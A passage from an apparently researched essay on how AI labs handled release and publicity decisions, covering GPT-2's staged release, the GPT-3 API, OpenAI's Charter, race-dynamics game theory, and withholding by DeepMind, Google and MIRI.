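| May | 355 million parameters | A Seattle team announces Grover, a model for generating fake news, but holds back the largest version |
| June | | Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, announces that he has copied the full GPT-2, then decides not to release it |
| August | 774 million parameters | NVIDIA publishes code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model but not the model; two students at Brown University release a copy of the full GPT-2 |
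| September | | Salesforce releases a 1.6-billion-parameter model; the Seattle team releases the largest Grover |
| November | 1.5 billion parameters | |

By August, OpenAI had spoken with five organizations that had replicated GPT-2, according to VentureBeat. Shevlane estimated that the staged release delayed malicious users from downloading a comparable model by four to seven months. A senior member of OpenAI, to whom Shevlane gives the pseudonym Cameron, admitted that the replications contributed to the decision to release the full version.

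During the delay, OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and forums where people had spread disinformation or organized hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues reported finding some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but only a few explicit plans and no direct misuse. The people discussing misuse showed little technical skill. OpenAI could not tell what sophisticated criminals or governments were doing, although it knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

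Solaiman and colleagues believed that press coverage of GPT-2's announcement had prompted the talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May. If so, OpenAI's warning gave some potential abusers the idea, a drawback of using a showcase as a warning.

OpenAI also gave four outside groups access to the larger models. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge fake news stories that the models had generated. Readers found the most readable stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66 percent of the time. For the two larger models, the rate was about 75 percent, statistically similar to that for real New York Times articles. A second study, which did not hand-pick the stories, also found only a small difference between the two largest models. So holding back the largest model after releasing the 774-million-parameter version in August probably prevented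 little additional harm.

### A rehearsal for more dangerous models

The best defense of OpenAI's decision to restrict GPT-2 is that it let the lab practice holding back a model that was only somewhat worrying. AI researchers normally put their code and models online as soon as they publish a paper. If that habit were still in place when someone built a truly dangerous model, it might be too late to change it.

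Cameron told Shevlane that staff began experimenting with GPT-2 in 2018 and wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Some people advised OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections. By the winter, Cameron was generating fake stories about Brexit on his laptop at an airport and was shocked by how good they were. But he said the decision to restrict the model was also "a symbolic thing". He expected people to laugh at it, but thought that researchers needed to start changing their habits then to be ready in five years, when it would be very important.

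Leahy's case shows that this argument could persuade people. He first assumed that OpenAI was hoarding GPT-2 out of greed, and he spent about 200 hours copying it. Clark explained to him how propagandists might use such a model, but Leahy still leaned toward releasing his copy. Then a researcher at MIRI told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that it was important for AI developers to feel able to take their time over safety. Leahy immediately changed his mind because he did not want to be remembered as the first person to break the new norm. He made this decision before he learned that his copy was much worse than the original.

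Some companies also followed OpenAI's lead. Hugging Face, which was building a chatbot, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 thought OpenAI exaggerated the danger of fake news but waited out of respect for its colleagues there. According to Cameron, NVIDIA kept its trained model private to avoid bad publicity. Google, Microsoft and Facebook later withheld some of their models or code because of possible misuse or offensive output.

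Shevlane thinks companies found this easier than universities did because managers can block a publication and companies employ lawyers and public relations staff who worry about scandals. OpenAI also helped organize a dinner in March 2019 where researchers and managers discussed whether labs should check for malicious uses before publishing. They did not agree, but a leader of one major lab left wanting to look into doing so.

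OpenAI could have withheld GPT-2 without announcing it, but then other labs could not have followed its example. Cameron thought OpenAI's publicity had changed companies' incentives, because they could no longer present every new AI system as good news.

However, the way OpenAI ran the experiment encouraged some researchers to undermine it. Researchers who wanted to study how to detect machine-written news found OpenAI's terms for access to GPT-2 too restrictive and built their own model, Grover. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access. Leahy said OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into "a myth", which made copying it seem exciting.

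Google's cloud computing business gave all these projects free access to its chips, even as other parts of Google were becoming more cautious about releasing language models. Leahy used about $43,000 worth and the Brown students about $500,000 worth, though one of the students thought a patient person could train a copy for less than $10,000. The same student told Shevlane that Google wanted more papers based on models that people could easily train only on its chips. The Google team asked the students to release their model quietly, because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention.

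In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a large group of academics proposed that a neutral board, rather than the lab, should choose who gets early access to a model. Auditors who depend on a lab for access may be afraid to publish unflattering results. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that some researchers still recommended staged release, but that it works only if the model does not leak. The image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer first let people use it online.

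### The charge of a publicity stunt

Many AI researchers were unimpressed, and some called the announcement a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed a handful of journalists beforehand, and some researchers complained that reporters could try GPT-2 before scientists could. A month after the announcement, OpenAI set up its capped-profit company, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. A model that sounded too powerful to release could have helped attract that money.

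Critics also thought GPT-2 was less of a breakthrough than OpenAI implied. One of them mocked its score on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which researchers measure in *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*)

A perplexity of 18 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 18 equally likely words. GPT-2 lowered the record on this test from 18.3 to 17.5. The critic joked that this small improvement must have made GPT-2 dangerous. But perplexity was a poor measure of what worried OpenAI, since a small improvement can accompany a big difference in how coherent a page of text seems to a reader.

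Shevlane offers a more charitable explanation of why researchers were so hostile. A lab can hardly warn people about a new ability without implying that it has achieved something new. Researchers compete for credit and already felt that company labs received too much of it, so they heard the warning as a boast. On this view, OpenAI would have faced the same accusation even if it had been sincere.

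Some evidence suggests that OpenAI did want to control the story. In January 2019, Google researchers blogged about a related language model and listed generating "realistic, long articles" among its exciting possible uses. Cameron recalled that this influenced OpenAI's plans. He did not expect Google to be as cautious about releasing its work, and he thought OpenAI should "try and frame this" before others discussed it. OpenAI therefore wanted to speak first, as a publicity-seeking lab would, but partly to focus the discussion on risk.

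Cameron also said that OpenAI had expected an awful reaction. He was defending a decision he had helped to make, but OpenAI's later conduct supports him to some extent. It negotiated legal agreements with outside researchers, searched for misuse for months and then published evidence that its fears had not come true. Publicity alone would not easily explain this work, because the announcement had already made headlines in February.

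OpenAI cared about its image. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at its office for a profile that MIT Technology Review published in February 2020. In a passage excerpted in Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World*, she attributed OpenAI's reputation partly to its steady supply of "headline-grabbing research". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), she also found a gap between what OpenAI stood for in public and how it behaved in private. OpenAI had started to develop a documentary to rival the film about AlphaGo.

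Hao also quoted from OpenAI's internal communications strategy. According to this document, OpenAI needed people to see it as the most trusted source on machine learning and AGI to influence governments. To earn that trust, it needed other researchers' support, so it should antagonize them only deliberately. The document makes it harder to treat publicity and warning as rival explanations, because OpenAI's staff saw a good reputation as a way to make officials listen. By that standard, GPT-2 was a mixed success, since it attracted a lot of attention but annoyed many of the researchers whose support OpenAI needed.

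### A split inside OpenAI

Hao later changed her view of the GPT-2 episode. For her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, she drew on interviews with more than 260 people who worked at OpenAI or were close to it. She told Big Think that the episode had taken her a long time to understand, and that she now considers it the first clash between OpenAI's "boomers", who expect AI to make the world rich and happy, and its "doomers", who fear that it could kill everyone.

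By her account, the doomers led the work on GPT-2. They wanted to advance quickly but release nothing, to allow time to make the technology safe. The boomers did not think GPT-2 needed to be withheld and resented the criticism they received for withholding it. After others released copies and no catastrophe followed, both sides began to change their minds.

Hao is one of OpenAI's harshest critics and thinks its founders wanted to dominate AI from the beginning, but even she does not treat GPT-2 as merely a stunt. In her account, the decision looked inconsistent from outside because OpenAI's staff disagreed about what they were building, so the company had no single motive.

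But Shevlane's interviewees remembered the episode less dramatically. They talked mostly about elections, disinformation and publication habits. They were also thinking about much stronger future systems, but they did not describe a struggle between two camps. They may have been reluctant to discuss internal quarrels, and Hao's sources may have exaggerated those quarrels after the bitter fight over Altman's leadership in 2023.

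Hao's explanation also better accounts for why OpenAI withheld GPT-2 than for why it announced the model. A lab that wanted only to gain time for safety work would have done better to tell nobody about it. Cameron's worry about Google and his hope of setting an example help explain the announcement.

### What the announcement told rivals

OpenAI's restrictions were aimed at people who might misuse GPT-2, such as spammers, most of whom could not afford to train such a model themselves. Competing labs could build their own if they knew it was worthwhile, and OpenAI gave them reason to think so by writing that GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of its predecessor and that it expected performance to improve further with more compute and data. Its paper also explained the method, and Leahy estimated that the code OpenAI published on February 14 was "basically 80% of what you need".

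This strategy was poorly suited to a lab worried about a race, because withholding the parameters did little to slow Google or Microsoft, while the announcement showed them a promising direction. OpenAI acknowledged that others would be able to reproduce its results and said only that its strategy limited how many organizations could do so at first. It also wrote that nobody could control such research without slowing down AI as a whole, and it did not propose a slowdown.

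Larger models soon followed. In August 2019 NVIDIA announced one with more than five times as many parameters as GPT-2, and in February 2020 Microsoft announced one with 17 billion. GPT-2 probably sped up this work a little, but rivals already had good reasons to try bigger models. Google had published its own successful language model, BERT, in 2018, and NVIDIA had an obvious interest in showing that its chips could train very large models.

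The norm OpenAI was trying to establish might also have reduced the danger of a race. If each leading lab expected the others to pause before releasing a risky system, it would have less to lose by pausing too. The companies that waited for OpenAI in 2019 gave some reason to hope that labs would follow such a norm. But they agreed only to delay releasing AI systems, while Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race concerns how much care teams take when building them.

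### GPT-3's deliberately dull paper

OpenAI handled its next model, GPT-3, very differently. It had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and needed more than 100 times as much compute. Users could give it a new task by describing the task and adding a few examples. Given an instruction to translate English into French, one translated phrase and the word "cheese", the model was supposed to continue with "fromage". GPT-3 could also answer trivia questions, correct grammar and write news articles that readers usually could not tell from real ones.

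OpenAI's researchers put the GPT-3 paper online in late May 2020 and announced it on Twitter, this time without a blog post. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI had delayed the paper for some months because of concerns about AGI. It then tried to release "just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis, that discussed the model's weaknesses and gave little prominence to examples of its writing.

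The delay is rare evidence that OpenAI kept quiet about a success because it feared where AI was heading. But Cameron said that a few months didn't "really count". He described waiting nervously in case another group published first, which would have hurt OpenAI badly. Competition for credit therefore limited how long OpenAI would stay silent, even when some of its staff thought silence was safer.

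OpenAI may also have had more self-interested reasons for publishing the paper quietly. The reaction to GPT-2 had hurt its standing among researchers, and its communications strategy was to stop annoying them unintentionally. A long technical paper with no warnings to the press was much less likely to annoy them.

### Why OpenAI sold access instead of releasing the model

In June 2020, OpenAI opened an application programming interface (API), its first commercial product. Customers could send text to GPT-3 on computers that OpenAI controlled and receive the model's continuation, but they could not download the model. OpenAI could check inputs and outputs, approve or reject developers who wanted to build GPT-3 into their products, and cut off anyone who broke its rules.

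According to Cameron, this began around January 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers, who had noticed that they learned more about a model when more colleagues tried it. Then people realized GPT-3 might be good enough to sell. OpenAI had "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and showing that it could make money would help its relationship with Microsoft.

Another OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". OpenAI could only withhold GPT-2 or release it permanently, but the API let the company allow useful applications, forbid harmful ones and change the rules as it learned more. Outside researchers could also study GPT-3 without OpenAI having to trust them with a copy, which removed one of the main reasons people had replicated GPT-2.

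These benefits depended on GPT-3 being hard to copy. Leahy, who by then thought researchers needed an open version to study its dangers, helped lead a group called EleutherAI that tried to build one. Google's free chips were no longer enough, so the group turned to CoreWeave, a former Bitcoin mining company, but a global chip shortage delayed the equipment. In February 2022 EleutherAI released a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Nobody had yet released an open model as large as GPT-3, whereas copies of GPT-2 had appeared within months.

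Shevlane does not claim that OpenAI planned all this for safety. The controls that prevent misuse also let OpenAI charge customers, so a purely commercial company would have wanted an API too. In 2015, OpenAI co-founders Musk and Altman had said that they wanted AI to be freely available to everyone, and Altman argued that many AIs would work together to stop "the occasional bad actors". By 2020, OpenAI was making money from restricted access and presenting it as the safer choice, though this may have been an honest change of mind.

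The API also did more to control customers than competitors. By early 2022, Microsoft and NVIDIA, DeepMind, the Chinese company Huawei and a South Korean company had all built models comparable to GPT-3. They mostly kept these models private, which limited misuse, but they could still compete to build the next one. Leahy thought GPT-3 had done serious damage by encouraging this competition. He told Shevlane that most researchers had previously thought it silly to simply make models bigger, and that this had helped to slow progress. He called OpenAI's demonstration that it worked "potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone has done, ever". He may overstate how much of a secret this was, since GPT-2 had already suggested that making models bigger worked, and other companies were training larger models before GPT-3's paper appeared.

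### A showcase staged by users

In mid-July 2020, early users of the API began posting their experiments online, and the most popular posts showed GPT-3 writing working computer code. Shevlane collected about 63,000 tweets from July 12 to 22 that mentioned the model. The rate rose from almost none to a peak of about 900 every three hours. Google searches for GPT-3 also peaked that month, nearly two months after the paper came out. Altman wrote on Twitter that the hype was "way too much" and that GPT-3 still made very silly mistakes.

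OpenAI decided who could use GPT-3 first, but it let those users choose what to demonstrate and publish what they found. Early customers who enjoy a new product tend to tell others about it. Their posts were also more convincing than OpenAI's own would have been, since readers did not have to wonder whether the company had picked the best results. The users may still have been selective, because people rarely share uninteresting failures.

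Shevlane found that the researchers hoped GPT-3 would not attract too much attention, while the people working on the product needed publicity to sell it. Altman's remark is consistent with either aim, since he may have wanted to calm people down or to keep customers from expecting more than GPT-3 could do.

In September 2020, Microsoft announced an exclusive license to GPT-3. Other customers could keep using the API, but only Microsoft could use the underlying model in its own products. Late that year, several of OpenAI's safety researchers left to start their own company. They did not publicly criticize OpenAI, but many outsiders assumed that they objected to its growing commercial interests, and usually cited the GPT-3 API as the example.

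## Whether publicity was consistent with fear of a race

The Charter that OpenAI published in April 2018 contains its best answer to the charge that people who feared a race should not have advertised their progress. DeepMind does not seem to have made a similar public commitment, but Hassabis could have defended his showcases with most of the same arguments.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it was concerned about "late-stage AGI development" becoming a race without enough time for safety precautions. It said it would stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It planned to settle the details case by case, but expected to make this switch when the other project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

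In its Charter, OpenAI said only that it feared a race near the end of AGI development. Until then, it meant to compete. It wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affected society, because arguing for safety and good policy would not be enough. It still published most of its research, but it expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew, and to share more safety, policy and standards research. The Charter has no rule about demonstrations. Because the race OpenAI feared was a later one, it could stage a Dota match in 2018 without contradicting itself.

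Brockman had described much the same plan in the January 2018 email that OpenAI later released. He wanted to move fast until the end, when he was prepared to lose. He asked for public demonstrations, and he wanted custom AI chips and a massive data center within three years. But he rejected a down-to-the-wire race, writing that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, using a Cold War slogan for preferring defeat to nuclear war.

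Brockman put these remarks under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's biggest tool, so he was thinking partly about its reputation. He was also writing to a donor who had threatened that afternoon to reduce his own involvement to near zero. The remarks may still have been sincere, but the race was just beginning, so nobody could yet test a promise about how it would end.

### The dangerous part was still far off

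Skipping precautions matters most when a lab is building something that could cause a catastrophe. A Dota program could not cause one, so a lab that rushed to finish it risked little more than an embarrassing defeat. On this view, labs could compete freely while their systems were weak and slow down once the systems became powerful. Early progress might even help safety researchers, who had few capable systems to study in 2017.

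Some people at OpenAI went further and argued that slow progress could be dangerous. If research stalled while chips kept improving, whoever found the right method could quickly scale it up on the spare hardware, leaving society little time to adjust. Researchers call this a *hardware overhang*. In July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that AI hardware would get ten times faster every year for four or five years. If he was right, an overhang would have been a serious problem. But OpenAI was poorly placed to use this argument because it wanted to build better chips itself, which would have added to the supply of hardware.

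The whole defense also depends on which years of safety research are lost when a showcase speeds up AI development. If showcases had sped up only the early years, safety researchers would have lost time when they had little to study. But the researchers and money that a showcase attracted in 2017 would still be in the field years later, speeding up the dangerous stage too.

The founders also expected the dangerous stage fairly soon. Sutskever thought computers might be fast enough for AGI in as little as four years, and that finding the right algorithm would take two to four years more. That could put AGI between 2023 and 2025. Under the Charter's two-year guideline, OpenAI might then have had to stop competing with a rival as early as 2021, about three years after it made the promise.

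A lab that postpones caution also has to recognize when to stop. OpenAI would have had to judge that a rival was probably within two years of AGI, although nobody had built AGI before and the rival might be hiding its progress. Showcases could have helped, since OpenAI could not step aside for a project it knew nothing about.

The promise became harder to keep once OpenAI had a large investor. In March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of the capped-profit company, which repeated that OpenAI was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if its own investors received nothing. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made preserving the promise his top safety demand during the negotiations with Microsoft, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered that the deal let Microsoft block any merger.

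thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the New Yorker's account of what followed. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. He now runs a competitor, so he is not a neutral witness, but Tech Brew reports that his notes also show him arguing for the clause. OpenAI might still have been able to stop competing without a merger, but Microsoft would have had little reason to welcome that either.

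OpenAI still cited the promise as a protection against late-stage racing in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). Altman omitted it from *Our principles* (2026), as Euronews noted in *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026). He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could involve a pause, but he did not say what would trigger one or promise to stop competing.

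These events came after most of the showcases, so they do not prove that OpenAI was insincere in 2018. But they illustrate how a lab that competes now and plans to stop later may, by the time it ought to stop, owe money and favors to people who want it to continue.

### Someone else would build it anyway

Altman had suggested to Musk in 2015 that nobody could stop the development of AI. If so, a lab that stayed out of the race would only leave others to build AGI.

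This argument is weaker than it looks, because even if someone is bound to build AGI eventually, a lab's work could make it arrive sooner. A race is dangerous because of haste, so a lab also has to show that its own work hardly changes the pace. OpenAI had some evidence for this. Sutskever estimated in 2017 that Google Brain, another of Google's AI labs, had about 100,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had 600. A lab that small might not have had much effect on when AGI would arrive.

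But the founders did not think their influence would be small. In the same memo, Sutskever wrote that with enough funding OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". A lab with enough influence to decide how AGI arrives is unlikely to have no effect on when it arrives. It could happen if two teams were a month apart, because a small push could then change the winner without changing the date much. However, Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that labs should fear such a close race.

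Even if AGI was inevitable, that gave OpenAI a reason to build it but not to publicize the work. OpenAI could have tried to beat Google to AGI without publicity.

### A demonstration does not give away the method

People who watched OpenAI's program beat Dendi at Dota 2 learned that it was good, but they could not have built a similar program from what they saw. A lab could therefore show its results even if it objected to sharing its methods.

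This distinction makes sense of Hassabis's behavior in January 2016. On January 2, he warned Musk that giving away AI code was not "some sort of panacea" for safety and could increase the danger. On January 27, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. His warning was about giving powerful tools to anyone who wanted them, and DeepMind did not release AlphaGo's code. But its paper in Nature explained how the program worked, and others later built strong Go programs using similar methods.

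OpenAI's founders quickly accepted Hassabis's point. According to the timestamps on emails reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, Musk forwarded the warning, received Sutskever's reply and agreed with it within an hour. Sutskever planned to share research at first, to help with recruiting, and to become more secretive as AI got closer, betting that the danger would come later.

The founders had already planned for dangerous inventions. In November 2015, Altman told Musk that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reports that OpenAI published Sutskever's reply in 2024, after Musk sued it for becoming closed and serving Microsoft. The reply helps OpenAI on this point because it shows that the founders expected to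 become more secretive years before they had a product to protect.

Waiting was a problem because OpenAI's most powerful rival could use its research immediately. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, explained this to Musk about an hour after Brockman sent his January 2018 email. He thought progress came mainly from computers, data and engineering, and that a published algorithm was harmless until someone ran it at a large scale. A company could copy such an algorithm almost at once, and Google had the hardware to use it. Karpathy wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept doing research in the open, it might be "making things worse" and helping Google "for free".

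Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever, telling them Karpathy was "exactly right". Karpathy had an interest in the outcome, since his solution was to attach OpenAI to Tesla, where he worked. But Sutskever had supplied an example the previous summer. When he listed OpenAI's achievements for Musk three weeks before the Dendi match, he included DeepMind's use of an OpenAI algorithm to get its "parkour" results, in which simulated figures learned to run and jump over obstacles.

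Karpathy criticized open research rather than demonstrations, so a lab could have met his objection by staging matches and publishing no papers. Rivals would still have learned which approaches were worth trying, as they did from the announcements of AlphaFold 2 and GPT-2. Keeping the method secret mainly stops people who lack the skill or hardware to work it out, and those people were not racing to build AGI.

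### Two labs deciding whether to go public

Labs may also have staged showcases because each expected the others to. Suppose, for example, that two labs each decide whether to stage a showcase. A lab that stages one gains 3 points in staff, money and prestige. But each showcase also speeds up the race, so both labs lose 2 points' worth of time for safety work.

| | B stays quiet | B stages a showcase |
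|---|---|---|
| A stays quiet | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −2, B gets 1 |
| A stages a showcase | A gets 1, B gets −2 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

A does better by staging a showcase whether B stays quiet (1 rather than 0) or stages its own (−1 rather than −2). B faces the same choice, so both go public and get −1, although both would have preferred the 0 from both staying quiet. This can happen even if neither lab is careless or hypocritical.

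Now suppose that a showcase earns the lab behind it only 1 point and still takes 2 points from each lab. A lab that goes public alone gets −1 instead of 0. If the other lab has gone public, a lab that joins in gets −3 instead of −2. Both labs therefore stay quiet.

More generally, a lab gains from its own showcase whenever the benefit exceeds 2, the share of the cost that it bears itself. But the labs are better off both going public than both staying quiet only if the benefit exceeds 4. Between 2 and 4, each lab gains by going public, even though both would be better off if neither did. Extra competitors increase the loss. With five labs and a benefit of 3, each lab still gains 1 point by going public, but if all five do so, each ends up with 3 − 10 = −7.

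Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analyzed this kind of trap while working at OpenAI. In their version, two companies choose between developing AI responsibly, which counts as cooperating, and cutting corners, which counts as defecting. A company should cooperate if

*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b* > *p* · *c* + (1 − *p*) · *d*

Here *p* is how likely the company thinks the other is to cooperate. If the company cooperates, it gets *a* when the other cooperates and *b* when the other defects. If it defects, it gets *c* and *d* in the same two cases.

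If staying quiet counts as cooperating, the first version of the example gives *a* = 0, *b* = −2, *c* = 1 and *d* = −1. The left side is 1 less than the right for any value of *p*, so even a lab that completely trusted its rival to stay quiet would do better by going public.

Askell and colleagues describe four other changes that encourage cooperation: a larger reward when both companies cooperate, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller reward from defecting alone, and a larger loss when both defect. Reducing the benefit of a showcase from 3 to 1 makes the last two changes. The reward for going public alone falls from 1 to −1, and the result when both labs go public falls from −1 to −3.

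They also note that cooperation is easier when companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the benefit is 3 again, and each lab agrees to stay quiet every year as long as the other does. A lab that breaks the agreement gets 1 point that year but −1 in every later year, so it loses overall if the competition lasts at least two more years. Such an agreement would have been unusually easy to monitor because showcases are public, whereas a lab can cut corners on safety in secret. The founders don't seem to have proposed one in their published emails. DeepMind and OpenAI would also have had to worry about Facebook and other companies outside the agreement.

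However, Askell and colleagues did not ask companies to keep quiet. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), OpenAI's summary of the paper, describes developers cooperating "not by ceasing to compete but by taking appropriate safety precautions". By that definition, a careful lab could stage as many showcases as it liked, which is a reasonable defense if the showcases leave everyone's precautions unchanged. But Askell and colleagues also argue that competition pushes companies to spend less on safety, especially when the leaders are close together. A showcase that makes rivals hurry therefore makes cooperation harder, even if the lab staging it is careful.

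The paper also recommends being transparent about safety work, because companies are more willing to take precautions if they can see others doing the same. A match against a champion is poorly suited to this purpose, because rivals learn how capable a lab is but almost nothing about how careful it is. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 was better because it gave rivals information about both.

### A careful lab needs the lead

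In the example, a lab that looks after its own interests has an excuse for publicity, but OpenAI had promised to do more, writing in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A lab with that duty should count the harm to everyone. In the first version of the example, a showcase brings 3 points of benefit and does 4 points of harm to the two labs combined, so such a lab should stay quiet even if its rival does not.

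OpenAI could still justify publicity if its own success would make AGI safer for everyone. The argument is that somebody will reach AGI first, and it should be a careful lab. A careful lab can stay ahead only with good researchers and a lot of compute, and showcases help it get both. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this argument, since a lab with a long lead has more room to take precautions.

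The defenses based on timing, inevitability and secrecy depend mostly on how far away AGI was, how much one lab changed the pace and what rivals learned from a showcase. These are factual questions that an outsider could consider without trusting OpenAI, though nobody could have answered the first two confidently in 2017. The argument for leading also depends on a factual question, whether showcases lengthened a lab's lead or helped others catch up, but it requires trust as well. One has to believe that the lab is more careful than its rivals and that it will use its lead to work on safety instead of trying to get further ahead. The Charter's promise to stop competing requires the same kind of trust.

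In January 2018, Brockman wrote to Musk that one reason to believe in OpenAI was that it was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Nobody had solved it by January 2021. Brockman may have believed his forecast, but it shows how easily a lab can overestimate its own ability to make AI safe.

DeepMind could make the same argument about itself. Hassabis considered OpenAI's approach dangerous, while OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis could become a dictator. The Partnership on AI was meant to bring the companies together, but Brockman believed that Hassabis had helped create it to "steal OpenAI's thunder".

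If each lab is convinced that only it can be trusted with AGI, each has a strong reason to hurry. That conviction resembles what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Askell and colleagues recommend correcting the belief that companies' interests are more opposed than they are. OpenAI's founders may have been right about Hassabis, but they relied on the sort of judgment that makes a race worse.

Their distrust also weakened the Charter's promise. OpenAI would help only a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project, and OpenAI itself would decide which projects qualified. In 2018 DeepMind was the rival most likely to reach AGI first. OpenAI could have concluded that DeepMind did not qualify and kept racing without breaking its promise.

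The founders did not fully trust one another either. In the September 2017 email objecting to Musk's demands for control, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that they had thought carelessly about what their own success would mean for the world. Given these doubts, OpenAI's founders could hardly expect a promise to be careful to persuade DeepMind to slow down.

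## Whether a lab could afford to stay quiet

Defenders of the labs argue that a lab that stayed quiet would have lost the people and money it needed to have any influence. Critics reply that publicity was a choice. The best available evidence is what happened to several AI organizations that held something back between 2018 and 2022.

A lab can keep outsiders from using a model or keep rivals from learning what it can do. Only keeping its abilities secret would have made much difference to a race. With GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI held back a model but publicized its abilities, and Google did much the same with LaMDA, a language model built for conversation.

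| What was held back | When it existed | When the public heard of it | When the public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research | From 2017 | Mostly never | No product |
| DeepMind's Gopher | December 2020 | December 2021 | Never |
| Google's LaMDA | By May 2021 | May 2021 | March 2023, in the chatbot Bard |
| Anthropic's Claude | Spring 2022 | Gradually, partly through research papers | March 2023 |

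### A year of silence about Gopher

DeepMind is the best example of a lab that staged showcases but kept quiet about a success. Its language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, dates the model to December 2020. DeepMind announced it a year later and never released it.

DeepMind had stayed quiet about a real advance. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, its model Gopher got 60 percent of the questions right, while GPT-3 got 43.9 percent. DeepMind already had Gopher when forecasters predicted in 2021 that the best model would reach about 57 percent by June 2022.

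DeepMind may not have meant to hide anything. In *Language modelling at scale*, Rae, Irving and Weidinger (2021) announced Gopher without explaining the year's delay. DeepMind published two other papers that day, one on 21 risks of language models and one on a more efficient design, so the researchers may have needed the year to finish. They promised that DeepMind would "remain cautious and thoughtful", but did not mention a race.

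DeepMind lost some attention by delaying. By December 2021, Microsoft and Nvidia had announced a model almost twice Gopher's size. Import AI (2021), Jack Clark's newsletter, described DeepMind as joining a club that already included Microsoft and the Chinese companies Inspur and Huawei. DeepMind also gave up any early revenue. Its vice president of research said selling Gopher was "not the focus right now", as Kahn (2021) reported in *DeepMind debuts massive language A.I. that approaches human-level reading comprehension*.

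There is no sign that DeepMind lost funding because of the delay, since Google paid its bills. DeepMind did fall behind OpenAI in language models for a while, but largely because around 2019 it underestimated how much models would improve as they grew, a mistake that more publicity would not have corrected.

### LaMDA and the researchers Google lost

Google presented LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2021, where Sundar Pichai played recordings of it speaking as the planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. Google said the model was still in research and needed more work on safety, accuracy and bias. The company let small groups try a limited version in August 2022, but did not offer a LaMDA chatbot to the public until March 2023. Google may also have waited because a chatbot that answered questions directly could threaten its search advertising.

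Google lost people because of this restraint. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had helped create LaMDA, pressed the company to let the public use it, according to the Wall Street Journal. They left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring both men back.

Google had already demonstrated LaMDA publicly, and the two men left because it would not release the product. Another demonstration is unlikely to have satisfied them, so their departure supports the defenders of showcases less than it seems to.

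Google's caution ended soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In February 2023 it rushed to announce Bard, with an advertisement in which the chatbot made a mistake about a space telescope. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a single day. Investors were probably reacting to the mistake but also feared that Google had fallen behind, so the loss was partly a result of having waited.

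### MIRI's policy of not publishing

MIRI, the nonprofit that had advised the White House in 2016, decided to keep most of its results private unless it explicitly chose to publish them. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced the policy in November 2018. He worried that research meant to make AI safer might also help people build powerful AI sooner. He also wanted MIRI's researchers to be able to pursue an idea without worrying about whether it would be safe to share, and to spend less time explaining their work to outsiders.

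Donors could no longer judge most of the work by reading it, but some kept giving. In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted MIRI about $7.7 million over two years, its largest grant to MIRI until then. Soares also invited engineers to apply for jobs when he announced the policy, so he evidently thought MIRI could still hire despite the secrecy.

At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that its main secret research had made slow progress. Secrecy may have contributed by depriving the researchers of outside criticism, but the problems were also very hard.

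MIRI is a poor comparison for OpenAI, however. It had a small staff and did not train large models, so a few loyal donors could support it. The two-year grant was less than OpenAI had spent in 2016 alone.

### Claude and the rumor that hurried ChatGPT

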